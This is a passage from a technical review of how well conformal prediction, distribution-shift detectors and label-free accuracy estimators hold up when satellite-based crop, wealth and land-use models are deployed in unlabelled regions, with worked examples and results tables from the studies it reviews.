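Few researchers appear to have tested conformal prediction on crop type or yield in an unseen region. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (2023) applies it to farm images but addresses coverage within groups of the data, not transfer between regions. The closest evidence comes from a global satellite image dataset with 62 land-use classes.

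Yang and Jin used 140,459 of these images, grouped into Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe, Oceania and "Other". They trained and calibrated prediction sets on one region at a time, with a target of 90% coverage, and tested them on all six. Sets from the Americas and Europe, which supplied 69% of the training images, fell far short of the target in other regions. Their worst regional coverage was lower than that of sets calibrated on "Other", which supplied only 0.05% of the training images. Yang and Jin suggest that a model trained on plentiful data produces small sets that suit its own region too closely, while a poorly trained model has to produce large ones. An operator who calibrates where labels are plentiful may get the most misleading sets. Yang and Jin's combined method kept coverage close to 90% even in the hardest region.

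Hore and colleagues repeated their experiment 50 times using the five named regions. Overall coverage averaged 88.6%, slightly below the 90% target, and the median set contained about 7 of the 62 labels. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania. Asia and Europe were harder, but the sets there were larger, so a user would have had some warning.

In both studies, the test images came from the same regions as the calibration data for the multi-source methods. The results show that these methods can handle a mix of known regions, but neither study tested them in a region without labels.

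### Poverty maps from satellite images

Yang and Jin also predicted a household wealth index from satellite images of 2,664 urban and 4,871 rural places. When they trained and calibrated on only one of the two groups, coverage on the other dropped as low as about 60%, against a target of 90%. The rural data produced short intervals despite the larger sample, because the distribution of wealth differed between the groups, so a user would have seen narrow ranges that often missed the true value.

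Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, mapped wealth across 38 African countries using surveys of about 68,000 neighbourhoods. Their model explained 75% of the variation in their wealth index. It also predicted the 5th and 95th percentiles for each neighbourhood, which should enclose 90% of the true values but enclosed only 79.5%. The team then measured how far the true values fell outside these limits in a separate calibration set and widened all intervals by the same amount, which raised coverage to 90.0%.

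The corrected intervals had a median width of 28.7 points. An interval that wide around the average neighbourhood spans everything from households with few durable possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators. With a 95% coverage target, standard conformal intervals placed only 34% of neighbourhoods definitively above or below a poverty line of 20 points. A version that controlled the two kinds of error separately, at 5% each, did so for 69%.

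In the coverage test, the training, calibration and test neighbourhoods were more than 9.5 kilometres apart but came from the same countries. When Pettersson and colleagues simulated aid programmes, they withheld whole countries from training but assumed a small local survey would be available for calibration. They recommend budgeting for such a survey in each deployment region and repeating it as conditions change.

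### Calibration points far from the targets

Sen and Saha studied how the location of calibration points affects coverage. They simulated 500 maps for each design, with 330 points for fitting the model, 166 for calibration and 5 as targets. Their method predicts each error from known errors nearby, then divides what remains by its expected size so that errors from different places are comparable.

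| Design | Standard method | Earlier spatial method | Sen and Saha's method | Coverage predicted for their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration points in one distant patch | 91.4% | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Targets in a block without nearby fitting points | 85.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| Errors related over different distances in each half of the map | 86.6% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 86.1% |

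Distance alone did not harm the standard method here, although it did in a smaller simulation with two clusters of points. In the other two designs, all three methods fell short of the 90% target.

The last column comes from a diagnostic that uses 200 extra labelled points from the target area. It compares the typical size of the standardised errors there with the size the threshold allows for. A ratio of 1 means about 90% coverage. At 1.38, errors are 38% too large, and if they are normally distributed, coverage is about 77%.

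Sen and Saha then tested their method on real measurements of fine-particle air pollution from 723 monitors in the United States. Average coverage was 87.9% when they withheld one state-level region at a time, compared with 89.8% when they withheld monitors at random. Although this drop was small, coverage differed widely between regions. For the 19 regions with at least 16 monitors, they used half of the monitors for the diagnostic and the other half to measure coverage, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

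| Regions, grouped by error ratio | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Middle third | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Highest third | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The diagnostic identified the regions with poor coverage, but its predictions matched actual coverage closely partly because both were averaged over 20 splits. Across those splits, nearly every monitor contributes to both figures, so an operator with one small sample should expect larger errors. The diagnostic also needs labels from the deployment region, though it can work with very few. In the smallest regions it used eight monitors, one fewer than a local 90% interval requires.

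## Detectors that compare new inputs with the training data

The guarantee behind prediction sets holds only if new fields resemble the calibration fields. A shift detector checks that resemblance by comparing images from the deployment region with the training images. It needs no labels, so an operator can run it before publishing a map. Some detectors measure how far each new input lies from the training data, while others train a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones.

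### Distance to the nearest training example

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed the dissimilarity index (DI), a distance measure for environmental maps, such as maps of soil or species. The DI compares places by a model's predictors, or inputs. For a crop model, these might be the highest NDVI of the season and the date it occurs.

To put the predictors on a common scale, one subtracts each predictor's mean in the training data and divides by its standard deviation. One then multiplies each predictor by its importance in the model, which can be measured by how much the error grows when its values are shuffled. The distance between two fields a and b is

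d(a, b) = √ Σ (weighted value for a − weighted value for b)², summing over all predictors

and the index for a new field is

DI = distance to the nearest training field / average distance between pairs of training fields

Suppose the peak date is three times as important as peak NDVI, so their weights are 3 and 1. A new field differs from its nearest training field by one standard deviation in each predictor. The weighted distance between them is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. If pairs of training fields are 3.8 apart on average, the DI is 3.16 / 3.8 = 0.83. A DI of 0 means the training data contains a field with identical predictor values, and the DI has no upper limit.

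The area of applicability includes every place whose DI is below a threshold. Meyer and Pebesma derive the threshold from cross-validation, which splits the labelled data into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. They compute a DI for every training point using only points from other groups, then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. The version they published in 2021 instead uses the largest value that is not an outlier, where an outlier exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Inside the area, the model's average error should match its cross-validation error.

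They tested the idea on 972 simulated mapping tasks. Each task had 25 to 100 sample points in Europe and a quantity computed from climate data, so the true value was known everywhere. In one task, with values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the actual error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The DI had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error at each place. Disagreement among the trees of the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) followed a different spatial pattern.

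The simulations favour the method in two ways. Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile from six candidates because it made the two errors agree across these same tasks. The simulated quantity also depended on climate in the same way everywhere, so the simulations included no concept shift. Under concept shift, the DI can be close to 0 while the prediction is wrong, as would happen with the two barleys.

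The area of applicability also depends on how the developer cross-validates. Meyer and Pebesma simulated this with 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, while holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area. Each estimate was close to the actual error within its own area, which was 0.024 for the first and 0.043 for the second. Outside the area, the stated error may therefore not hold, but the model could still be accurate enough for some uses.

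### Counting similar training examples

The DI depends on a single training point. If one unusual field in the training data resembles a new region, the whole region can fall inside the area of applicability. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many training points lie within the threshold distance of each new place. This count, called the local point density, is 0 outside the area of applicability and at least 1 inside.

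They simulated a quantity across Europe in the same way and trained one random forest on 100 randomly placed points and another on ten clusters of ten points. They used cross-validation to learn how error varies with either DI or density, and predicted the error across the map. The error predictions based on density were more accurate, with an R² of 0.74 for random points and 0.71 for clustered points, compared with 0.57 and 0.40 for DI. Places inside the area with few similar training points had errors above the cross-validation average, so knowing only whether a place is inside the area misses much of the variation in error.

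Density still overestimated the error badly in parts of the clustered map. The number of similar training points needed depends on how much the outcome varies under similar conditions, so one can be enough in some places while a hundred may be too few in others. Schumacher and colleagues also mapped plant species richness in South America from 703 sites. Parts of the western Amazon had a low DI but few similar sites, which makes them good candidates for new fieldwork. Nobody knows the true richness across the continent, so the researchers could not test the predicted errors in this example.

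### Mahalanobis distance in a network's features

A deep network takes in thousands of pixel values rather than a short list of predictors with known importance, and the distance between two raw images is a poor indicator of whether they show the same crop. Detectors for deep networks therefore usually compare features, the numbers that a layer inside the network computes from an image.

Features often vary together, so a plain distance can be misleading. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

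D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the new image's list of features, μ is the average of these lists over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For a classifier, one can compute the distance to each class's average and keep the smallest distance.

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image with both features one unit above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. An image with one feature one unit above average and the other one unit below has a distance of 4.5, because that combination is rare in the training data. The Euclidean distance is 1.4 for both images.

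The matrix has many entries to estimate (2,080 for an embedding of 64 numbers), so a small training set gives unreliable distances. The distance also depends on what information the network keeps in the embedding. Lehmann and colleagues found that some satellite encoders give cloudy images nearly the same embeddings as clear ones, so a distance computed from those embeddings would barely rise for cloudy images.

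### Classifiers that separate old inputs from new

Another way to detect a shift is to label every training image 0 and every deployment image 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The labels depend only on where an image came from, so this requires no knowledge of the crops. The operator holds back some images from both groups and scores the classifier on them. If the two groups have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing on average, so a score well above chance means the inputs have changed.

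The classifier's probabilities also show which images are most unlike the training data. When there are equal numbers of old and new images, the probability of "new" divided by the probability of "old" estimates the density ratio used in weighted conformal prediction.

A statistical test can turn the classifier's score into an alarm. With n held-out images, half of them old, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is therefore

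0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

| Held-out images | Accuracy that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.08% |

Suppose a new calibration brightens every pixel by one hundredth of a standard deviation. The best classifier based on brightness could tell old pixels from new ones with 50.2% accuracy. A test on 100 pixels would almost never detect the change, but a test on a million would almost always raise an alarm. At 10 metres per pixel, a million pixels cover only 100 square kilometres. The alarm would be correct, since the inputs did change, but the crop map would be practically the same.

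Neighbouring pixels make this worse because pixels from one field are nearly identical, so a million pixels may contain only a few thousand independent observations. If pixels from the same field end up in both the training and held-out sets, the classifier can score well by recognising individual fields, and could then separate even two halves of the same region. Putting each field or district entirely in one set avoids this.

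An operator could instead base the alarm on the size of the difference. For example, the alarm might go off only if the classifier separates the new region from the training region better than it separates two ordinary years within the training region. This removes the dependence on sample size, but a large difference can still be harmless. If new software rounds every pixel value to an even number, a flexible classifier could separate old images from new ones almost perfectly, even though the crop model's predictions would hardly change.

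### How TARDIS sorts unlabelled images

Images from a deployment region usually include some that resemble the training data and some that don't. An ordinary classifier test labels all of them "new". *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) presents TARDIS, a detector designed to separate the two groups before labelling them.

TARDIS passes training images and unlabelled new images through the existing model and records one layer's output values, called activations. It keeps the largest value in each channel, which gives one list of numbers per image. The k-means algorithm then groups similar lists into clusters. If training images make up less than a set share of a cluster, often 10%, TARDIS labels the new images in it as unfamiliar. At that threshold, new images count as familiar in a cluster of 40 training images and 60 new ones, but as unfamiliar in a cluster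 of 2 training images and 48 new ones. TARDIS then fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to these surrogate labels. The classifier gives any later image a probability of being unfamiliar, without any change to the original model.

Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS in 17 setups. Some used EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 Sentinel-2 images of Europe in ten land-use classes, and the rest used a dataset of buildings in disaster areas. In ten setups, they trained a land-use model without one of the classes and treated images of that class as unfamiliar. For comparison, they fitted the logistic regression with the true labels. The last column shows the share of familiar images that TARDIS wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

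| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC with true labels | AUROC of TARDIS | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Nepal floods | US Midwest floods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nine other classes | Pasture | 0.98 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Nine other classes | Annual crops | 0.92 | 0.91 | 32% |
| Nine other classes | Permanent crops | 0.92 | 0.89 | 33% |
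| Nine other classes | Highways | 0.63 | 0.56 | 88% |

In 13 of the 17 setups, the AUROC of TARDIS did not differ significantly from that of the version with true labels. But all the new images in these tests were unfamiliar, so labelling every new image as unfamiliar, as an ordinary classifier test does, would have reproduced the true labels exactly. The comparison shows that clustering did little damage, but it does not test whether clustering can separate familiar from unfamiliar images in a mixed set.

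The choice of layer matters more than these small gaps. The supplement to *Distribution Shifts at Scale* compares ten layers, using the true labels. The false-alarm rate ranged from 9% to 77% for Eastern Europe and from 8% to 83% for highways. The poor result for highways may therefore come from the layer rather than from anything about roads. Ekim and colleagues write that they used the best layer for each experiment, yet the main results report a 78% rate for highways even with true labels, compared with 8% for the best layer in the supplement. An operator with no examples of the coming shift could not choose the best layer.

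Ekim and colleagues report that TARDIS detected unseen classes with an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.90 for softmax confidence. But the ten individual results for TARDIS average 0.88, and even the version with true labels averages 0.91. If the individual results are right, TARDIS did slightly worse than softmax confidence on these tests. The results for the final classifier are also inconsistent. Ekim and colleagues report that removing it lowered the AUROC for rivers from 0.97 to 0.79, but the main results give the complete method 0.81 for rivers.

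### Whether the detected shifts did harm

Ekim and colleagues did not report the accuracy of the underlying models, reasoning that TARDIS does not change it. The omission makes little difference for the ten unseen classes, because a model mislabels every image of a class it lacks. The near-chance result for highways therefore means that TARDIS missed a real failure of the model.

Interpreting the results for the seven changes of place, time or disaster requires knowing the model's accuracy. A land-use model trained in Western Europe may work just as well in Eastern Europe, in which case an AUROC of 0.89 measures how well TARDIS detects a harmless difference. The supplement gives accuracy for only one of these setups, in which a model trained on images from Hurricane Matthew was 76.9% accurate on images of an earthquake in Mexico. Ekim and colleagues attribute the modest accuracy partly to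 the shift, but readers can't tell whether accuracy fell without knowing what it was on hurricane images.

They then applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, trained on the Fields of The World benchmark. They compared 500 benchmark images with 1,200 images from random places on land. TARDIS most often flagged deserts and polar regions, such as the Sahara, inner Australia and Iceland's glaciers, which do look unlike farmland. But a model that finds no fields in the Sahara is usually right, so an alarm over unfamiliar farmland would be much more useful for a field map.

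Once the activations are available, the final classifier takes 0.003 seconds per image of 6.6 square kilometres, so it could cover mainland Africa in under four hours. That estimate appears to exclude the time to run the field model up to the chosen layer.

In one analysis, Ekim and colleagues did compare the detector with accuracy, plotting the field model's F1 score against the skewness of the detector's scores for 21 countries or regions in the benchmark. Skewness is high when nearly all of a country's images look familiar and only a few get high scores. Countries with low skewness, such as Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam, tended to have low F1 scores. But skewness explained only 16% of the variation in F1 between countries, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The field model had also trained on labels from these countries, so the comparison doesn't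 test deployment in a country without labels.

### Shift and harm in crop mapping

The table gives a crop case for each combination of shift and harm, with an invented number of districts for each.

| | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs differ from the training data** | Prithvi receives images of Urbana from outside the growing season, and its accuracy is 0.10 instead of 0.76 (20 districts) | Canola fields look unusual in an abnormal season, but the yield forecast is still accurate (60 districts) |
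| **Inputs resemble the training data** | Spring barley in a warm region has the growth curve of the training region's winter barley (5 districts) | A corn-belt site has a similar season in another year (115 districts) |

Suppose a model is deployed in 200 districts, and a detector flags every district where the inputs have shifted and no others. It flags 80 districts, but accuracy has fallen in only 20 of them, so three quarters of its alarms are false from the operator's point of view. It also misses 5 of the 25 districts where accuracy fell, because the inputs there did not shift. A more sensitive detector would not help, because this one already finds every shift. Reducing these errors requires information about how the inputs affect the predictions, which some newer monitors try to use.

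*Drift ≠ Error* (2026) monitored a version of Prithvi adapted to forecast canola yields on the Canadian Prairies. It compared an ordinary season, 2022, with an abnormal one, 2021, using both county averages and forecasts at 30-metre resolution. It measured Mahalanobis, Euclidean and cosine distances, both between the inputs and between the model's internal features. Cosine distance compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall magnitude.

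Both types of distance gave early warning that 2021 was different. But the model predicted some samples far from the training data accurately and made large errors on some close to it. For example, a field that has dried out early may look unlike anything in the training data and still have an obviously poor harvest. Another may look normal from above even though hot weather has damaged its flowers and reduced the number of seeds. The study covers one crop in one region and a single abnormal season, so it doesn't establish how often distance is a poor guide to error elsewhere.

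The same problem appears between countries. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) trained maize yield models on several African countries and tested them on a country left out of the training data. Errors were largest for Rwanda, at more than 2,100 kilograms per hectare against an average yield of 3,993. They were smallest for Kenya and Tanzania, whose yields have almost the same distribution. Nigeria, with an average yield of only 1,256 kilograms per hectare, was also hard to predict, though its records gave only approximate locations. The study identifies these differences in yield as the main obstacle. A detector that compares images does not measure these differences, and measuring them directly requires yield records from the new country.

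Researchers could use the 37 scenes from Kolluru and colleagues to test whether Mahalanobis distance predicts accuracy for crop types. They would need to compare distance and accuracy scene by scene, because an average over regions could hide exceptions like those in the canola study.

### Combining distance with uncertainty

SHRUG-FM, the disaster-mapping system by Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues, combines distances from the training data with the ensemble uncertainty of its burn scar, flood and landslide maps. It is designed to predict which maps will fail, so its tests measure those failures directly.

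The system checks whether a place is physically unusual. For elevation, slope, forest cover and similar properties, it computes the place's percentile among the locations used to pretrain the foundation model. It also estimates how many pretraining locations lie nearby.

Next, it measures how unusual the image's embedding is. Storing every pretraining embedding would take too much space, so the team grouped them into 64 clusters and kept the centres. One score is the distance to the nearest centre, divided by the average distance within that cluster. The other, the nearest centroid distance deficit (NCDD), compares the nearest centre with the rest:

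NCDD = sum of the distances to the other centres − (k − 1) × distance to the nearest centre

where k is the number of clusters. With three clusters and distances of 1, 5 and 6, the score is 11 − 2 × 1 = 9, and the image clearly belongs to one cluster. With distances of 4, 5 and 6, it is 11 − 2 × 4 = 3, and the image fits none of them well.

A decision tree with at most three levels combines these scores with the average entropy and mutual information of the ensemble. In one example for burn scars, the tree first rejects images with a low NCDD, then rejects any remaining image on which the ensemble members disagree strongly. The person checking a rejected map can therefore see which rule rejected it.

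Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues also trained trees on subsets of the signals. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed maps from successful ones.

| Signals | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical features only | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Embedding distances only | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble uncertainty only | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Distances and uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
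| All signals | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Embedding distance predicted failure fairly well for burn scars, slightly better than guessing for landslides and not at all for floods. Adding it to uncertainty helped slightly for burn scars and landslides. Physical features did not help on any task, and the system did slightly better without them. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues kept them because they help analysts understand a warning. The density of nearby pretraining locations appeared in every decision tree for floods, and the researchers take this as evidence that the system flags regions far from the pretraining data. The table doesn't support this, since flood detection improved from 0.725 to 0.739 without the physical features and density.

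After the full system dropped the half of the images it rated least reliable, the model still failed on 9% of the remaining burn-scar images, 11% of the remaining flood images and 43% of the remaining landslide images. Only the burn-scar result was better than with mutual information alone. When flood images were dropped by NCDD, the model failed on 23% of those that remained, slightly more than its failure rate on all the flood images.

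Distance may have given weak results partly because the system measures it from the foundation model's pretraining images, which come from 250,000 locations worldwide, rather than from the much smaller labelled set that taught the model to recognise floods. A type of landscape can be common in the pretraining images but absent from the labelled set. For a crop model, distance to the labelled fields might be more informative, but Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues did not test this. Training the decision tree also requires labelled examples of success and failure, which an operator in an unlabelled region would have to get from elsewhere.

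## Estimating accuracy without labels

A shift detector can show that the inputs have changed, but not how accurate the crop map is. Label-free accuracy estimators use labelled fields from the training region and unlabelled images from the deployment region to produce an accuracy estimate, such as 71%. Deterioration tests use similar data to check only whether accuracy has fallen. Both require assumptions about how the two regions differ, because the same images are compatible with very different accuracies.

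### Why images alone do not determine accuracy

Suppose a model labels a field maize if its NDVI curve has a high peak and soybean if the peak is low. The table shows 1,000 invented fields from the training region.

| True crop | High peak | Low peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Soybean | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The model is right about 750 fields, so its accuracy is 75%. In the deployment region, the operator has 1,000 unlabelled fields, of which 450 have a high peak and 550 a low one. The model's accuracy there depends on why the numbers of high and low peaks changed.

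| Assumption | Correct among high peaks | Correct among low peaks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: each kind of peak indicates the same crops as before | 312 | 471 | 78% |
| Label shift: each crop has high peaks as often as before, but the crop proportions differ | 90 | 540 | 63% |
| Concept shift: the two crops have swapped places under each kind of peak | 138 | 79 | 22% |

Under covariate shift, 69% of fields with a high peak are still maize and 86% of those with a low peak are still soybean. Under label shift, the counts fit only one mix of crops, 100 maize fields and 900 soybean fields, because 90% of 100 plus 40% of 900 is 450. All three assumptions fit the images perfectly, so collecting more images would make the counts more precise but would not show which assumption is right.

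Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the deployment region without assumptions that leave only one possible relation between inputs and correct labels there. This holds even with unlimited labelled data from the training region and unlimited unlabelled images from the deployment region.

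For two classes, the proof starts from two different relations that both fit the data. For some inputs, maize is more likely under relation A than under relation B, and for others soybean is. A classifier that answers "soybean" for the first group and "maize" for the second has a higher error under A than under B, although the images are identical. Estimating accuracy for every possible classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new region. The differences between A and B may cancel out for one particular classifier, but the operator cannot count on that.

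No single method can therefore be right under both covariate shift and label shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping classes, but a sign error in their derivation leads them to claim too much, that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. The errors are the same if the classes are equally common in the training data and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between them. The general result does not depend on this example.

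An operator therefore has to choose an assumption using information from outside the images. Official crop statistics, for example, could show whether the region really grows nine times as much soybean as maize.

### Estimates from confidence scores

The simplest estimators use only the model's confidence. The table gives invented confidences for ten held-out fields from the training region, eight of which the model labelled correctly, and ten unlabelled fields from the deployment region.

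| Region | Confidence for each field | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.823 |
| Deployment | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.680 |

The average confidence method estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence in the deployment region, here 68%. It assumes that the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident there on average.

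Difference of confidences corrects for errors in calibration that the labelled fields reveal. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, give the formula as

estimate = accuracy in the training region − (mean confidence in the training region − mean confidence in the deployment region)

In the example, the estimated accuracy is 0.80 − (0.823 − 0.680) = 0.657, or about 66%. The method assumes that accuracy falls by exactly as many points as confidence does.

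Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled training-region fields above it equals the model's accuracy on all of those fields. The share of deployment fields above the same threshold is the accuracy estimate. In the example, a threshold of 0.65 works because the model is right on eight of the ten training fields and eight have confidence above 0.65. Only five of the ten deployment fields are above it, so the estimate is 50%. ATC can also use entropy in place of confidence.

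ATC requires the number of wrong fields above the threshold to equal the number of correct fields below it, so that the two kinds of mistake cancel. The choice of threshold guarantees that these numbers are equal in the training region, and the method assumes that they are also equal in the deployment region.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple artificial setting. The classifier uses one feature that always separates the two classes and another whose relationship to the classes changes in the new region. But if the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values in the new region, ATC overestimates accuracy. Thinner canopies could narrow the range of NDVI like this.

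### Weighting labelled fields and comparing models

Importance weighting scores the model on labelled fields from the training region, but gives more weight to fields that are common in the deployment region:

estimate = average of (weight × 1 if the prediction is correct, 0 if it is wrong)

Under covariate shift, the weight is the density ratio that weighted conformal prediction uses. In the maize and soybean example, a field with a high peak gets a weight of 450/650 = 0.69 and one with a low peak gets 550/350 = 1.57. These weights give the 78%. This weighting assumes that the training region contains every kind of field found in the deployment region.

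Under label shift, the weight depends on the crop. Maize falls from 500 fields to 100 and gets a weight of 0.2, while soybean rises from 500 to 900 and gets 1.8. These weights give the 63%. The operator can infer the new proportions from unlabelled fields only if the crops look different enough. If 65% of both maize and soybean fields had a high peak, the operator could not infer the mix of crops from the number of high peaks.

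Weighting whole time series is difficult, so Garg and colleagues tested a simpler version that groups fields by the model's confidence. Suppose high-confidence predictions are right 90% of the time and low-confidence ones 50% of the time. If the share of high-confidence predictions falls from 60% to 30%, estimated accuracy falls from 74% to 62%. This version assumes that predictions with the same confidence are equally accurate in both regions.

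Another estimator trains two models in the same way as the members of a deep ensemble and uses the share of unlabelled fields on which they disagree as the estimated error. Suppose that, for a group of fields, a share p of many such models would answer maize and the rest soybean, and that a share p of the fields really are maize. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

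This is also the probability that two randomly chosen models disagree. If p is 0.8, both probabilities are 32%. The estimate therefore assumes that the models' vote shares match the true proportions of crops in the deployment region. The models may all make the same mistake with the two barleys, in which case the estimated error is zero.

### How close the estimates come

Garg and colleagues compared these estimators on image and text datasets. One was FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images in 62 building and land-use classes. They used others to test whether the estimators still work when a familiar class contains new subtypes. A crop example would be a model trained on a "cereals" class of wheat and barley, then used where farmers grow teff. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. The team computed the estimates after applying temperature scaling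 fitted to labelled source data.

| Estimator | FMoW-WILDS | Living things, familiar subtypes | Living things, new subtypes | Objects, new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.8 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 4.5 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Weighting by confidence | 4.3 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| Agreement between two models | 5.7 | 9.9 | 23.5 | 29.6 |
| ATC with entropy | 2.7 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 18.3 |

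ATC was the most accurate in every column, but its error was still 11 to 18 points on new subtypes. That is too imprecise for an operator who needs to know whether accuracy is 60% or 75%. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the error of average confidence, which was 33.5 points on FMoW-WILDS without it.

Labelled examples of other shifts improved accuracy estimates, but less than switching to ATC did. Garg and colleagues used shifts within familiar subtypes to learn how differences of confidences relate to accuracy, then applied the relation to new subtypes of living things. This reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while ATC's average error was 10.2 points without this fitting.

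Later methods also use the mix of predicted classes. Deng and colleagues argue that a model that is performing poorly often assigns most inputs to a few classes, so a good score should be high only when predictions are both confident and varied. One of the 12 scores they compare is the mutual information used for ensembles, calculated across fields instead of models. It equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If the model gives one field a 95% probability of maize and another a 95% probability of soybean, the score is 0.49. If it gives both fields a 95% probability of maize, the score is 0. But a district that grows only maize would also score 0, even with a perfect map.

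Deng and colleagues found that scores combining confidence and variety generally tracked accuracy best. Their preferred score, the nuclear norm, remained reliable when classes were moderately unbalanced, but severe imbalance, which is often present in crop data, can still cause problems. An operator would also need labelled test sets to convert the scores into accuracy percentages.

All these estimators depend on the outputs of the model under test, or of models trained on the same labels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to reduce this dependence by adding predictions from CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. Their method, FRAP, works in these steps:

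1. It rescales CLIP's probabilities with a temperature that brings them as close as possible to those of the model under test.
2. It averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. It measures how well the tested model's probabilities match this average.
4. It counts the images whose match exceeds a threshold chosen on labelled data, much as ATC does.

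Li and colleagues compared FRAP with older estimators on ten groups of image datasets, including FMoW. FRAP's average error was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for the next-best method, COTT, which compares the model's probabilities with an assumed mix of classes. FRAP's error rose to 7.32 points with a different general model, SigLIP, so the benefit of outside information was small and depended on which model supplied it. CLIP would also be a poor reference for many crops because it learned from ordinary images, not a season of infrared measurements. A separately developed crop map might work better if it does not share the tested model's mistakes.

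### Two estimators on Prithvi's crop maps

The comparisons by Garg and colleagues and by Li and colleagues did not include a crop or field map. Kolluru and colleagues did not test accuracy estimators, but they published Prithvi's accuracy and mean confidence at eight sites, both in and out of season. The estimates and errors below were calculated for this report from those figures, using average confidence and difference of confidences.

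In season, mean confidence differed from true accuracy by 0.06 on average, although the gap was 0.19 at Giurgiu in Romania. Out of season, the average gap was 0.25. The table shows each out-of-season estimate after correction with the in-season result from the same site. At Kearney, for example, confidence fell by 0.086, from 0.846 to 0.760. Subtracting that drop from the in-season accuracy of 0.844 gives a corrected estimate of 0.758.

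| Site | True accuracy out of season | Average confidence | Corrected estimate | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbana | 0.102 | 0.565 | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Kearney | 0.359 | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.399 |
| Giurgiu | 0.187 | 0.610 | 0.424 | 0.237 |
| Dimmitt | 0.229 | 0.524 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| Santa Maria | 0.433 | 0.619 | 0.560 | 0.127 |
| Wichita Falls | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.665 | 0.106 |
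| Rainy River | 0.477 | 0.606 | 0.582 | 0.105 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs | 0.532 | 0.560 | 0.533 | 0.001 |

The corrected estimate is too high at all eight sites, by an average of 0.20. The correction removes only the overconfidence that already existed in season, which is why it helps most at Giurgiu. The method assumes that accuracy and confidence fall equally when the images are badly timed, but accuracy fell by an average of 0.27 and confidence by only 0.07. At Wichita Falls, the correction made the estimate worse because the model had been slightly underconfident in season.

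Accuracy fell by more than 10 points at seven sites, but an alarm triggered by a fall of that size in estimated accuracy would have caught only two of them, Urbana and Santa Maria. Multiplying the fall in confidence by a fixed factor would not solve the problem, because accuracy fell about as much as confidence at Thizy-les-Bourgs, three times as much at Urbana and 40 times as much at Giurgiu.

The correction also requires labels from each site, which an operator in an unlabelled region doesn't have. A more realistic version learns the correction from the four United States sites in season, where mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.026. Subtracting this from the confidence at the four foreign sites gives these errors:

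| Foreign site | Overestimate in season | Overestimate out of season |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.00 | 0.10 |

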